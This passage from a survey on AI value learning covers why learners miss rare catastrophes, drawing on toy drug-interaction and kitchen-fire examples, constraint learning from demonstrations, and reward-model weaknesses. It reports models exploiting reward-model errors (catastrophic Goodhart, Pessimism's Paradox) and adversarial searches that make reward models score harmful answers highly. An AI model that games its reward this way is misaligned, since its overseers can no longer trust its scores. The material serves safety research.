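Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic functions exist, but they stress that they do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. They describe the function in their proof as "not particularly natural" and expect that most natural functions that pass a strict test would be well aligned. Estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the functions that training might produce. An obvious candidate gives simpler functions a higher probability, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and they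 point out that the choice of language can make a given function's probability arbitrarily large or small. The section on reward models covers measurements of extreme errors in trained networks.

A smooth function can also lead to a bad outcome without any spike. Elsewhere in the paper, a restaurant agent cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction, as its owners do, but weighs them differently. It may serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them. But this error extends beyond a tiny region, so ordinary tests are much more likely to find it than to find a spike.

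### Missed dips and false peaks

An agent can therefore choose a disaster because its learner missed a real dip in value or produced a false peak. Smooth learners are prone to missing dips, while irregular learners are more likely to produce false peaks because their functions can rise sharply between the points where they were trained or tested.

Strong optimization affects these errors differently. Suppose one option in a million is disastrous, and an agent draws $N$ options at random and takes the one with the highest estimated value. The table shows the chance that it takes a disastrous option.

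| Estimated value of the disastrous option | $N = 1$ | $N = 10$ | $N = 1{,}000$ | $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0001% | 0.000002% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Better than 99.9 percent of options | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.04% | practically 0 |
| Better than every other option | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |

A false peak that rises above everything else belongs in the last row. The agent is unlikely to find it in a small search but very likely to find it in a large one, so Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which a later section describes.

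A missed dip can belong in any row. If the surrounding actions are mediocre, the learner's estimate for the disaster is mediocre too, and a stronger search makes the agent less likely to choose it. The danger is greatest when the dip lies among the best actions or just beyond them. This can easily happen when the property that makes an action useful also makes it dangerous in excess. For example, a medicine may work better as the dose increases, until the dose becomes toxic. A learner that has seen only safe doses and extends the trend linearly will rate the toxic doses highest. A Gaussian process is less likely to make this mistake because its estimates usually return to a neutral starting value far from the data.

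The table also assumes that the agent can choose among all options at once. But a household robot that finds a burning pan has only three actions to choose from, and it will pour water if the estimate for water is the highest of the three. In situations with few actions, even a weak optimizer can pick a missed dip.

Limiting the slope of the learned function makes false peaks less likely, but it also makes real dips in the training data harder to represent. Suppose the robot's developer limits the slope to 4 per unit, and the training data give water on burning oil a value of −100. A function that matches this value can't give water on the burning log, one unit away, more than −96. The learner then has to either value water on burning oil far above −100 or value water on a burning log so low that the robot never uses it.

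## Isolation depends on how actions are described

If the robot's description had put the burning log and the burning oil 30 units apart instead of 1, a slope limit of 4 would have let it value both correctly. So Premise 3, that some catastrophes are spikes, depends on how the learner describes them.

### Two safe drugs that kill together

Suppose a medical program has to value combinations of drugs. The drugs and numbers below are invented.

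| | No second drug | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first drug | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Drug A | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Drug B | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Drug C | 3 | −100 | 6 |

Every combination is worth the sum of its parts except C with X, which kills the patient. If the program has not seen C and X together, adding their values gives an estimate of 3 + 5 = 8, which is also the only number that keeps the table's rank at 2.

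Now describe the same treatments by what they do in the body. An enzyme breaks down drug X, and drug C blocks 90 percent of that enzyme. Assume that

$$\text{level of X in the blood} = \frac{\text{dose of X}}{\text{share of the enzyme still working}}$$

with the normal dose and the normal level both set to 1.

| Treatment | Enzyme still working | Level of X | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, normal dose | 100% | 1 | 5 |
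| X, three times the normal dose | 100% | 3 | −10 |
| X, ten times the normal dose | 100% | 10 | −100 |
| X, normal dose, with drug C | 10% | 10 | ? |

The combination now has the same level of X as a tenfold overdose, which the program's data list as fatal. The program can therefore fill in −100 for the combination, although nobody has ever taken the two drugs together. Records of overdoses show what a level of 10 does, and a laboratory test of drug C shows how much of the enzyme the drug blocks.

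Here the learner doesn't need to see any harmful pair, because it knows how the features produce the outcome. When it completed a table with known features, it had to see other pairs with the same features cause harm.

Describing drugs by mechanism also greatly reduces the testing needed. A thousand drugs form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. If 50 enzymes matter, the program needs 100,000 measurements, two for each drug and enzyme, of how strongly the drug blocks the enzyme and how much the drug depends on it. The same measurements cover the triples, provided the program also has an accurate model of how the effects combine.

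A poor description can make hazards look more isolated. If the program recorded only the colour of each tablet, a family of dangerous combinations would look like unrelated accidents. A developer could add a column headed "lethal" so that no lethal pair would be isolated, but someone would have to know which pairs were lethal to fill it in. The learner needs a useful description before the disaster happens.

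### Abrupt consequences and abrupt values

The patients' values in this example are simple. They want relief and they do not want to die. The jump from 8 to −100 comes from the chemistry. A learner can keep the two apart by valuing outcomes and leaving it to a world model, a model of what actions lead to, to predict them:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid s,a)\,V(o)$$

Here $o$ is an outcome that includes everything relevant that follows from the action, $P(o \mid s,a)$ is its probability, and $V(o)$ is its value. Even if $V$ is simple, $Q$ can jump wherever a small change in the situation leads to a very different outcome.

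Suppose the learner's values are off by at most $\epsilon$ for any outcome, its predicted probabilities put at most a share $\delta$ of the total on the wrong outcomes, and the best and worst outcomes differ in value by $R$. Its error for any action is then at most

$$\epsilon + R\,\delta$$

In the fire table, $R$ is 112. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the error is at most about 2, even for pouring water on burning oil. If the world model assigns the fireball zero probability when the true probability is 90 percent, the limit rises to about 102. The learner no longer needs to have seen this disaster, but its world model must be accurate where the consequences change.

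Some values change abruptly between actions that look alike. For example, taking a neighbour's bicycle can look identical on camera with or without permission. Perfectly predicting where the bicycle will be does not help distinguish the two cases unless the description of the outcome also includes whether the neighbour agreed.

For outcomes that nobody has rated, de Font-Reaulx turns the idea of inferring values from other values into a formula. The value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus its impact on everything else the person cares about. For one such thing, $x$, the formula reduces to

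$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big(V(x)-V(\neg x)\big)\big(P(x\mid o)-P(x\mid \neg o)\big)$$

where $\neg$ means "not". If death has a value of −100 and survival 0, and taking both drugs raises the chance of death from 0.1 to 90 percent, the impact is −100 × 0.899, or about −90. The relief from the drugs can add at most 8.

In this formula, $P$ stands for the person's own beliefs. A patient who thinks the drugs are harmless together expects no impact on survival, so the learner would correctly conclude that the patient wants both. De Font-Reaulx raises the same problem with a smoker who believes smoking hardly affects health, and leaves open whether an AI should serve what such a person wants or what they would want if they knew better. A system meant to foresee catastrophes that its users overlook has to use its own probabilities instead of theirs.

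De Font-Reaulx supports the proposal with an argument rather than experiments, and adds that standard value learners lack the structure the proposal needs. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a reward function from behaviour. If someone gets a flu vaccine, it may assign reward to vaccination itself. It then cannot infer that the person wants to avoid flu, or predict what they would think of an action that could give them flu.

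### Similarity that matches human judgment

Many learners have no explicit world model and predict the value of a new action from the values of similar ones. Suppose a learner knows that putting water on a burning log is worth 12 and putting petrol on a fire is worth −100. It predicts the value of putting water on burning oil by averaging the two, weighted by similarity. If the log case gets 90 percent of the weight, it predicts 0.8. If the petrol case gets 90 percent, it predicts −88.8.

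Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested how much the choice of similarities matters. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as paying for a coffee or stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was from 0 to 100, and others rated how similar the actions were to one another. They then trained a learning program on 25 of the actions. Each time, the program chose one of ten actions and received that action's ethical rating as a reward. Afterwards it made 1,000 choices among the other 25 without further learning. A choice counted as bad if people had rated the action below 50.

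| Source of the similarities | Bad choices per 1,000 while learning | Bad choices per 1,000 among new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 38 | 18 |
| Length of the description | 594 | 438 |

Similarities from language models fell between these extremes. The more closely a model's similarities matched people's, the fewer bad choices the program made among new actions (correlation −0.69). Wynn and colleagues also use a simplified mathematical model to show that misjudging how a new action relates to the known ones does more damage than misjudging how the known ones relate to each other.

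The result supports the idea that a good description makes value learning safer, but the human similarity judgments had an advantage. People had compared all 1,225 pairs, including those that involved the "new" actions, so they had already identified which actions each new one resembled. None of the actions was catastrophic, either. People who don't know about oil fires may well judge putting water on burning oil to be very similar to putting water on burning paper, and a learner that relies on their judgments would make the same mistake.

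Nine large language models did better still when they chose actions directly from the text. Most of them averaged fewer than one bad choice per run. They had already learned a lot about everyday morality, so the test was too easy to show how they would handle a danger missing from their training.

### The value or the surface feature

A model that knows the relevant concepts may not generalize along them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) ties a moral value to a superficial feature and then separates them. A user might repeatedly choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model then has to predict whether the same user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

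Nine models followed the value in only 30 percent of about 105,000 trials, where random guessing would give 50 percent. Individual models scored from 23 to 40 percent. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25 percent, while telling them to follow the deeper value raised it to 33 percent.

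The examples fit both explanations equally well, so following the formal style is not an error of logic. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect link between value and style is a worst case. Their test shows which explanation the models follow when the examples can't distinguish between the two. If a household robot had the same tendency, it might learn from a hundred fires successfully put out with water that people like water on flames, rather than that they want the fire out.

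The models could recognize the values when the prompt named them, so the difficulty seems to be working out which value explains a series of choices. All nine models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind today's best. The experiment also taught them only through examples in a prompt, and training on such choices might give different results.

### Learning from what careful people avoid

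Under premise 4, catastrophes seldom or never appear in the data, but people's efforts to avoid them do. Suppose the robot watches an experienced cook deal with a burning pan. The tap is within reach, yet the cook goes to the cupboard for a lid. The robot estimates the value of using water at 16 and the value of using the lid at 12. If the cook could have used water and wanted what the robot thinks people want, then using water must have a drawback that the robot's estimate misses.

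Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, made this inference precise. If an expert is safe and takes the most efficient permitted route to a goal, every more efficient route must break some rule. In one example, a robot must find the forbidden squares in a five-by-five grid, which has $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden squares. Four demonstrations show that the squares they pass through are allowed, which leaves 256 possibilities. Each shorter route that the demonstrators didn't take must contain a forbidden square, which leaves 3.

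They also prove that a robot that moves at most $\Delta x$ in one step can be certain only about forbidden states within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the forbidden region. That is often enough, because a robot that moves in short steps can't reach the middle without crossing the edge. But the robot may not be able to learn the whole edge. For example, a demonstrator who minimizes path length and walks straight past a hazard reveals nothing about it, since no shorter route exists.

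This method assumes that the robot knows the exact consequences of its actions. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) instead learns a model of the consequences from the safe demonstrations. Its method makes small random changes to the expert's actions inside this model, keeps the changes that would have earned more reward, and trains a network to treat those as violations. On five simulated robots, this reduced violations by 35 to 97 percent compared with an earlier method that also used data from possibly unsafe behaviour. For one four-legged robot, unsafe steps in a 1,000-step run fell from about 88 to 3.

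*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) penalizes unfamiliar states more directly. Its algorithm, SafeQIL, uses a network to estimate the probability $\phi$ that a state came from the demonstrations, and the agent receives a penalty of $\log \phi$. The agent loses 0.7 points in a state with a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 points in one with a probability of 0.01. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the demonstrator's action in a matching demonstrated state.

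SafeQIL learned from 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated driving and navigation tasks. Its safety cost was 30 to 92 percent lower than that of an agent with no safety rule. In one navigation task, the cost fell from 49 to 34, but the reward also fell from 27 to 5. The human demonstrators had a cost of 0 and a reward of 11, so SafeQIL was both less safe and less successful than they were.

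SafeQIL checks whether a state is familiar, but not whether an action is. A burning pan is a familiar state if the cook has demonstrated how to deal with one. If the agent pours water on the pan, it gets no penalty until it reaches the next state, a fireball, which is unfamiliar. The agent may therefore have to cause the disaster during training, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

All these methods need demonstrators who know about the danger, and some way to tell whether they don't take an action because it is dangerous, because they can't, or out of habit. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies competent people whose demonstrations are slow and broken into segments only because they control the robot through a restrictive interface. A robot that assumed every faster movement was dangerous would learn rules that nobody intended. Watching people with different goals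 can help. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) gives the example of drivers who take different routes but all keep their distance from other cars.

What the robot learns from the cook also depends on how the action is described. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) treats a ban on an action as a special case of a ban on features. The cook's choice is consistent with "never pour water on this pan", "never pour water on a burning liquid" and "never pour water on a fire". The first rule wouldn't apply to a different pan in another kitchen, and the third would stop the robot from using water to put out a burning log.

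### When the world model is wrong

A learner that values outcomes correctly can still cause a disaster if it predicts the wrong outcomes. For example, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never showed it entering one of two forbidden areas. When the model simulated the car driving into that area, it predicted that the car would reappear in a safe place. A safety system that relied on these predictions would have had no reason to stop the car.

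One approach treats uncertainty as a possible danger. Several networks predict the next state, and if their predictions disagree by more than a set limit, the system counts the state as a failure and steers away from it. The limit is chosen so that most transitions like those in the training data pass. This could protect a robot from a hazard it has never seen, as long as the networks disagree about it.

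Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives and then added a slippery zone where the car went 1.5 times as fast as before. The networks' disagreement stayed low there, and the safety systems that relied on such signals let the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's own system compares each prediction with what the car then observes. When the errors grow, it considers a wider range of possible states and acts on the worst of them. It steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

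That works because the car starts to slip before it reaches the obstacle. The robot gets no such warning when it puts water on burning oil. Its predictions about the kitchen may be accurate until the water lands.

### Hidden facts and new kinds of harm

An accurate world model is also not enough if the agent can't see the fact that decides the outcome. Suppose one in a thousand patients who ask for drug X already takes drug C and doesn't mention it. To the medical program, all of these patients look alike. The average value of giving them X is

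$$0.999 \times 5 + 0.001 \times (-100) = 4.895$$

so the program recommends it. The fatal combination is no longer even a spike in the program's table, because it has disappeared into an average. More data of the same kind would only make that average more precise.

The program could ask each patient about drug C. Withholding X from the one patient in a thousand would raise the average to 4.995, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers the average by less than 0.1 points. But the program needs information that the answer matters. The same problem arises when a language-model agent mistakes a production system for a test system.

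An agent may foresee a new kind of harm and still not realize that it is bad. Seo and colleagues point out that a robot's training data lacks most of the ways a Jenga tower can fall, but these are only new ways to cause a familiar harm. Suppose instead that a pain implant works better than any drug but also sends recordings of the patient's conversations to its manufacturer. A program that describes outcomes only by symptoms, side effects and survival could predict all three perfectly and still recommend the implant to everyone.

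If the program's world model included the recordings, de Font-Reaulx's formula could supply part of the missing value. A patient might lose a job or a marriage because of the recordings, and the program may already have learned how much people care about those. The formula can use that for the impact terms, but it can't supply the intrinsic value $r(o)$. If patients would object to the recordings even if nothing came of them, the program won't predict the objection unless it has other evidence of how people feel about privacy.

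### What remains isolated

Some disasters are isolated under every description the learner has. In these cases, the learner's ratings, demonstrations and knowledge of how the world works all fit a harmless outcome at least as well as the disastrous one. For example, before anyone discovers that drug C blocks the enzyme, the table of mechanisms lists the enzyme as fully working and predicts a value of 8 for the combination, as the drug-by-drug table did. A pharmacologist with the same information would predict the same value.

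These disasters are far fewer than the spikes in a drug-by-drug table, where any fatal interaction the learner hasn't seen can be a spike. Premise 3 is therefore true, but for a learner that uses everything known about causes and values, it applies mainly to undiscovered mechanisms, facts the learner can't observe or doesn't know to ask about, and harms unlike anything people have judged before. It applies much more widely to a learner that relies on surface similarities, and the *Deep Value Benchmark* suggests that capable models can behave like such learners even when they have the concepts to do better.

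New observations can sometimes reveal an unknown mechanism before it does harm. If a patient on drug C took a tenth of the normal dose of X, the level in the blood would be 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, which is safe. A blood test would show ten times as much X as expected, and the program could correct its table. This works only if the harm shrinks with the dose and someone measures the level before giving more.

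## Evidence from reward models

Once a pharmacologist discovers that drugs C and X are lethal together, people can teach a learner to avoid the combination. They may still have trouble conveying how bad it is, because developers of language models seldom ask them for numbers such as −100. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model on these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

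### How comparisons become scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard version. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

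Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it reduces $\log(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's.

Only the gap matters. If one adds 50 to every score for a prompt, the predicted choices stay the same, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. If an answer loses to its rival with probability $p$, the gap is

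$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An answer that loses 99.9 percent of the time therefore sits only 6.9 units below its rival.

Suppose one language model always gives an answer scoring 0. A second model usually gives a slightly better answer, scoring 0.1, but with probability $q$ it gives a catastrophic one, scoring −6.9. The second model has the higher average score if $0.1(1-q) > 6.9q$, which holds when $q$ is below about 1.4 percent. The improvement that outweighs this risk is tiny, since an answer that scores 0.1 higher wins only 52.5 percent of comparisons.

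| How often the catastrophic answer loses | Units below its rival | Risk that a gain of 0.1 outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 4.4% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.1% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 1.4% |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 | 0.7% |

If people would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of death for such a small improvement, the fatal answer should score about −100,000. Comparisons between the two answers could never establish a score that low. Measuring a gap of $g$ takes roughly $e^g$ comparisons, because with fewer the worse answer will probably never win. A gap of 20 would take almost 500 million comparisons.

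This problem is separate from the sampling problem in the earlier sections. It remains even if the training data include the catastrophe thousands of times.

### What the calculation assumes

The 99.9 percent figure assumes that raters choose the catastrophic answer once in a thousand comparisons, perhaps by clicking the wrong button, and that the reward model reproduces that rate. If raters never chose it, the reward gap under the formula would grow towards infinity. Its actual size would then depend on when training stopped and how strongly the developer penalized large weights, but still not on the amount of harm.

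The push also fades quickly. Its strength equals the probability the model still gives to the rejected answer, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.001 when they are 6.9 apart. It fades in the same way for every kind of mistake. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares an obvious spelling error with dangerously wrong medical advice. If both lose to a correct answer nearly 100 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model treats them as equally important.

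The calculation is also based on comparing the catastrophic answer with only one other. If the catastrophic answer loses 99.9 percent of the time to a merely harmful one, and the harmful one loses 99.9 percent of the time to a good one, the two reward gaps add up to 13.8. Reaching −100,000 would take about 14,500 such steps.

Finally, the calculation assumes that developers maximize the average score and that the model faces a trade-off. A household robot that can either put a lid on the burning oil or pour water on it only needs to score the lid higher, by any margin. The size of the gap matters when the higher-scoring option carries a risk, or when improving behaviour on some prompts worsens it on others. In one of Whitfill and Slocum's training runs, the average loss fell, but 27 percent of the tracked prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with.

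### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method of training on comparisons alone can always find the model that people like best. Their proof resembles the argument about two tables that differ in a hidden cell. Suppose one language model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a stylistic one. One developer cares more about the medical prompt and another about the stylistic one, but both rank the answers to each prompt the same way. Their comparison data are therefore identical, so any method must choose the same model for both developers, which is wrong for one of them.

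Some developers have tried to include the strength of a preference when training reward models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticizes several of these attempts for lacking a model of how people label preference strength. HelpSteer2, for example, multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strongly the rater preferred the better answer. The multiplier could be 3 whether the rejected answer was fatal or only useless.

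Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 amounts. They trained models to predict these amounts by minimizing the squared error, which lets a model represent a very large gap if someone reports one. On held-out data, the error in the predicted amounts was 56 percent lower than for a model trained only on comparisons. The models trained on amounts picked the preferred answer about as often as the comparison model (51.6 percent against 51.1), but did better when Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by the amount at stake (56.7 percent against 52.8).

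The experiment shows that people can supply useful information about magnitude, but it doesn't test catastrophes. In the team's example of a high payment, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just the error message "#NAME?". The amounts were also hypothetical, and large ones were rarer than the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so the data contain few, if any, preferences as extreme as those against catastrophic actions.

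### Heavy-tailed errors

In RLHF, developers usually penalize the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the trained one. If the penalty is one unit of reward per unit of divergence, the ideal trained model is the Boltzmann optimizer described earlier, with $k = 1$. Training then reduces the odds of a catastrophic answer relative to the alternative answer by a factor of about a thousand when their rewards differ by 6.9. This is considerable protection for a single prompt, provided the reward model gives the catastrophic answer a low score.

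In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when the scores are wrong. They write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error, and ask how often the original model's answers get extreme scores. As $t$ grows, the probability of a score above $t$ falls at least exponentially if the distribution is light-tailed, and more slowly if it is heavy-tailed.

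Suppose that before training, the probability that a model's answer scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$, which is heavy-tailed. If the trained model gave answers scoring above 1,000 one percent of the time and otherwise behaved as before, its average score would rise by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.15. If it instead gave answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, its average score would rise by about the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. If the original probability were $e^{-t}$, the KL divergence would be close to 10 in both cases.

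Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores have heavy tails, a model can achieve any average score with arbitrarily little divergence. If the extreme scores come from errors, the model's true value may be no higher than before. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means a failure to improve, a much weaker sense than in the earlier sections. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty on divergence lets the true value grow without limit.

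To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for random text and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked approximately normal, which would make them light-tailed. One outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores for random text were also light-tailed.

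An adversarial search for text that Starling would score highly achieved a best score of 2.24, compared with Llama's average of 0.33. Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write that text, however. Writing it one percent of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 and increase the divergence by more than 13 units.

This is reassuring about false peaks in these two models, though both are small and old. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. A random sample of 16,000 would miss a type of answer that occurs once in a million samples 98 percent of the time.

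The results are much less informative about missed dips. If the true value of an answer is −100 and the reward model scores it 1, the error is 101, but the score looks ordinary in a histogram. Kwa and colleagues note that scores can be light-tailed even if the true values and the errors are both heavy-tailed, but they don't expect this in practice. A smooth generalizer that fails to detect disasters would produce this combination, because each large error cancels a large harm in the score.

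They also point out that limiting the size of rewards prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can create a different problem. Investment returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. Limiting rewards is therefore safer when extreme scores are errors, but more dangerous when those scores are accurate.

### Searching for wrongly scored answers

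Developers don't have to wait for random samples to reveal mistakes. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide a search for its own failures. Their method, REFORM, looks both for bad answers with high scores and for good answers with low ones. To find the first kind, it does the following:

1. Train a language model on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad answers.
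2. At each point in an answer, take the five tokens that this model considers most likely.
3. Choose the token that gives the highest reward, with an adjustment intended to keep the text fluent.
4. Keep the finished answer if it outscores the good answer in the original comparison.

The search for good answers with low scores works the same way, except that it uses a language model trained on the normal preferences and minimizes the reward.

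In one failure, a reward model gave a score of 2.1 to instructions for a cyberattack on a bank and −1.2 to a refusal written with erratic capital letters. In another, a misspelled answer about stealing personal data scored 6.0, while the original answers scored 3.4 and 2.8.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied the search to the 5 percent of training comparisons that the model already fitted best, added the corrected failures to the data and retrained the model from scratch. They tested it on answers with extra verbiage, capitalized harmful words, repeated phrases or misspellings. Retraining improved robustness on average but slightly reduced it for capitalization. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on another.

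*ARES* (2026) also repairs a reward model after an adversarial search. The reward model's accuracy on a difficult set of prompts that a model should refuse rose from 78.7 to 94.8 percent.

Both projects test adversarial error. Their searches could find an isolated catastrophe, but only if some part of the process can identify it as bad. A language model trained on reversed preferences can write many variations of answers that people have already rejected. If nobody has rejected the advice to pour water on burning oil, the search is unlikely to propose it. REFORM's evaluation also relies on the language models Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to confirm which answers are harmful. These models would probably flag the advice about burning oil, but not advice that leads to an undiscovered drug interaction. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim to find every failure.

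### Accuracy on safety benchmarks

The safety part of *RewardBench 2* contains 450 prompts about potentially harmful requests. For each prompt, a reward model has to pick the right response from four, so guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. Among the leading models of mid-2025, accuracy ranged from 88 to 97 percent.

A model that scores 97 percent still gets about 14 of the 450 prompts wrong. As with the personalized low-rank models described earlier, the score doesn't measure how serious those mistakes are. Even a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate of up to 0.7 percent on similar prompts, at 95 percent confidence, and the 450 prompts may not include any that resemble a rare disaster.

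A reward model's high accuracy can also depend on the exact wording of the test. *Reward Auditor* (2025) altered the safety questions of two benchmarks in realistic ways and found that nearly all the reward models it examined were at high risk of failing.

Newer work mostly uses the same kind of measurement. *RM-OPD* (2026) evaluates reward models on 35,184 samples from eight public test suites and reports accuracy for all of them. One suite has 740 safety questions, so misjudging one fatal case would lower the score on those questions by 0.14 percentage points.

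*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) comes closer to measuring magnitude by testing whether models can rank responses by the severity of a violation. But a ranking doesn't show how much worse one violation is than another. The test pairs are constructed in the same way as the training data, and the paper makes no claim about generalization to very different pairs. All of these benchmarks measure average error, under normal or altered wording, and none tests a catastrophic action separately from similar actions.

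### Reward models that estimate their uncertainty

A reward model that can't predict a catastrophe might at least produce a high uncertainty estimate. A common method trains several scoring heads on the same data and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares this method with three others, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. No method was best in every case, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Gains diminished as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

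*RewardUQ* measures calibration by grouping predictions with similar probabilities and comparing each group's average prediction with how often people made the predicted choice. One confident endorsement of a fatal answer changes the average of a group of 1,000 predictions by at most 0.1 percentage points. *RewardUQ* also deliberately omits tests in which a language model optimizes the scores.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each answer an interval that should contain its true reward 90 percent of the time. They set the interval's width using held-out examples from the same distribution as the training data. With finite samples, the guarantee holds only on average over such examples, so the 10 percent of answers whose true rewards fall outside their intervals could include every catastrophe. A stronger guarantee, for each input,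 holds only as the amount of calibration data approaches infinity, and under further assumptions. They warn that severe distribution shifts during optimization could make the intervals unreliable.

They scored each method on the half of the test samples it was most confident about. On a safety dataset, their method had a mean squared error of 0.013 on this half, compared with 0.042 for the best competitor. This is useful if a developer can ignore or double-check the uncertain half. But the measurement would exclude a catastrophe that the model was rightly uncertain about, and a catastrophe that it confidently misjudged would count as a single error.

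The way they use uncertainty in training is better suited to false peaks than to dips. In their example, a language model writes four responses to a request for a brief tip. The reward model gives 20 to a long-winded one and 8 to a good one. Because the average is 9, ordinary training would encourage the bad response and discourage the good one. Pan and colleagues multiply each response's deviation from the average by

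$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where the noise term grows with the width of the response's interval. A suspicious high score then has little influence, but so does an uncertain low score. If the reward model correctly suspects that an unfamiliar answer is disastrous, this rule weakens the warning.

One could instead lower the score of every uncertain answer, but, as with the world models in the previous section, this fails if all the heads make the same mistake. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that models first trained conservatively on fixed data can still learn to exploit a reward model's errors when they later train on their own outputs.

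### A separate model for harm

*Safe RLHF* (2023) separates helpfulness from harm. People compare answers on each quality, and developers train a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm. As *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) explains, the cost model also learns from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. This gives it information about the boundary between the two that comparisons alone don't contain. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states the training problem as

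$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

where $d$ is the permitted average cost. The algorithm keeps a moving average of the costs and adjusts the weight it puts on harm accordingly.

A large gain in helpfulness can no longer justify breaking the limit on harm, which is an improvement. But the cost model also learns from comparisons, so it can compress magnitudes in the same way. Suppose the limit is 0, and the cost model assigns 6.9 to a catastrophic answer and −0.1 to every other answer. The language model can then give the catastrophic answer 1.4 percent of the time and keep its average cost within the limit. Slight improvements in harmlessness can now offset the small risk of catastrophe, as slight improvements in helpfulness could before.

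*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* doesn't guarantee that the trained model will respect the limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. A limit on the average would still allow the 1.4 percent, even if the model were guaranteed to meet it.

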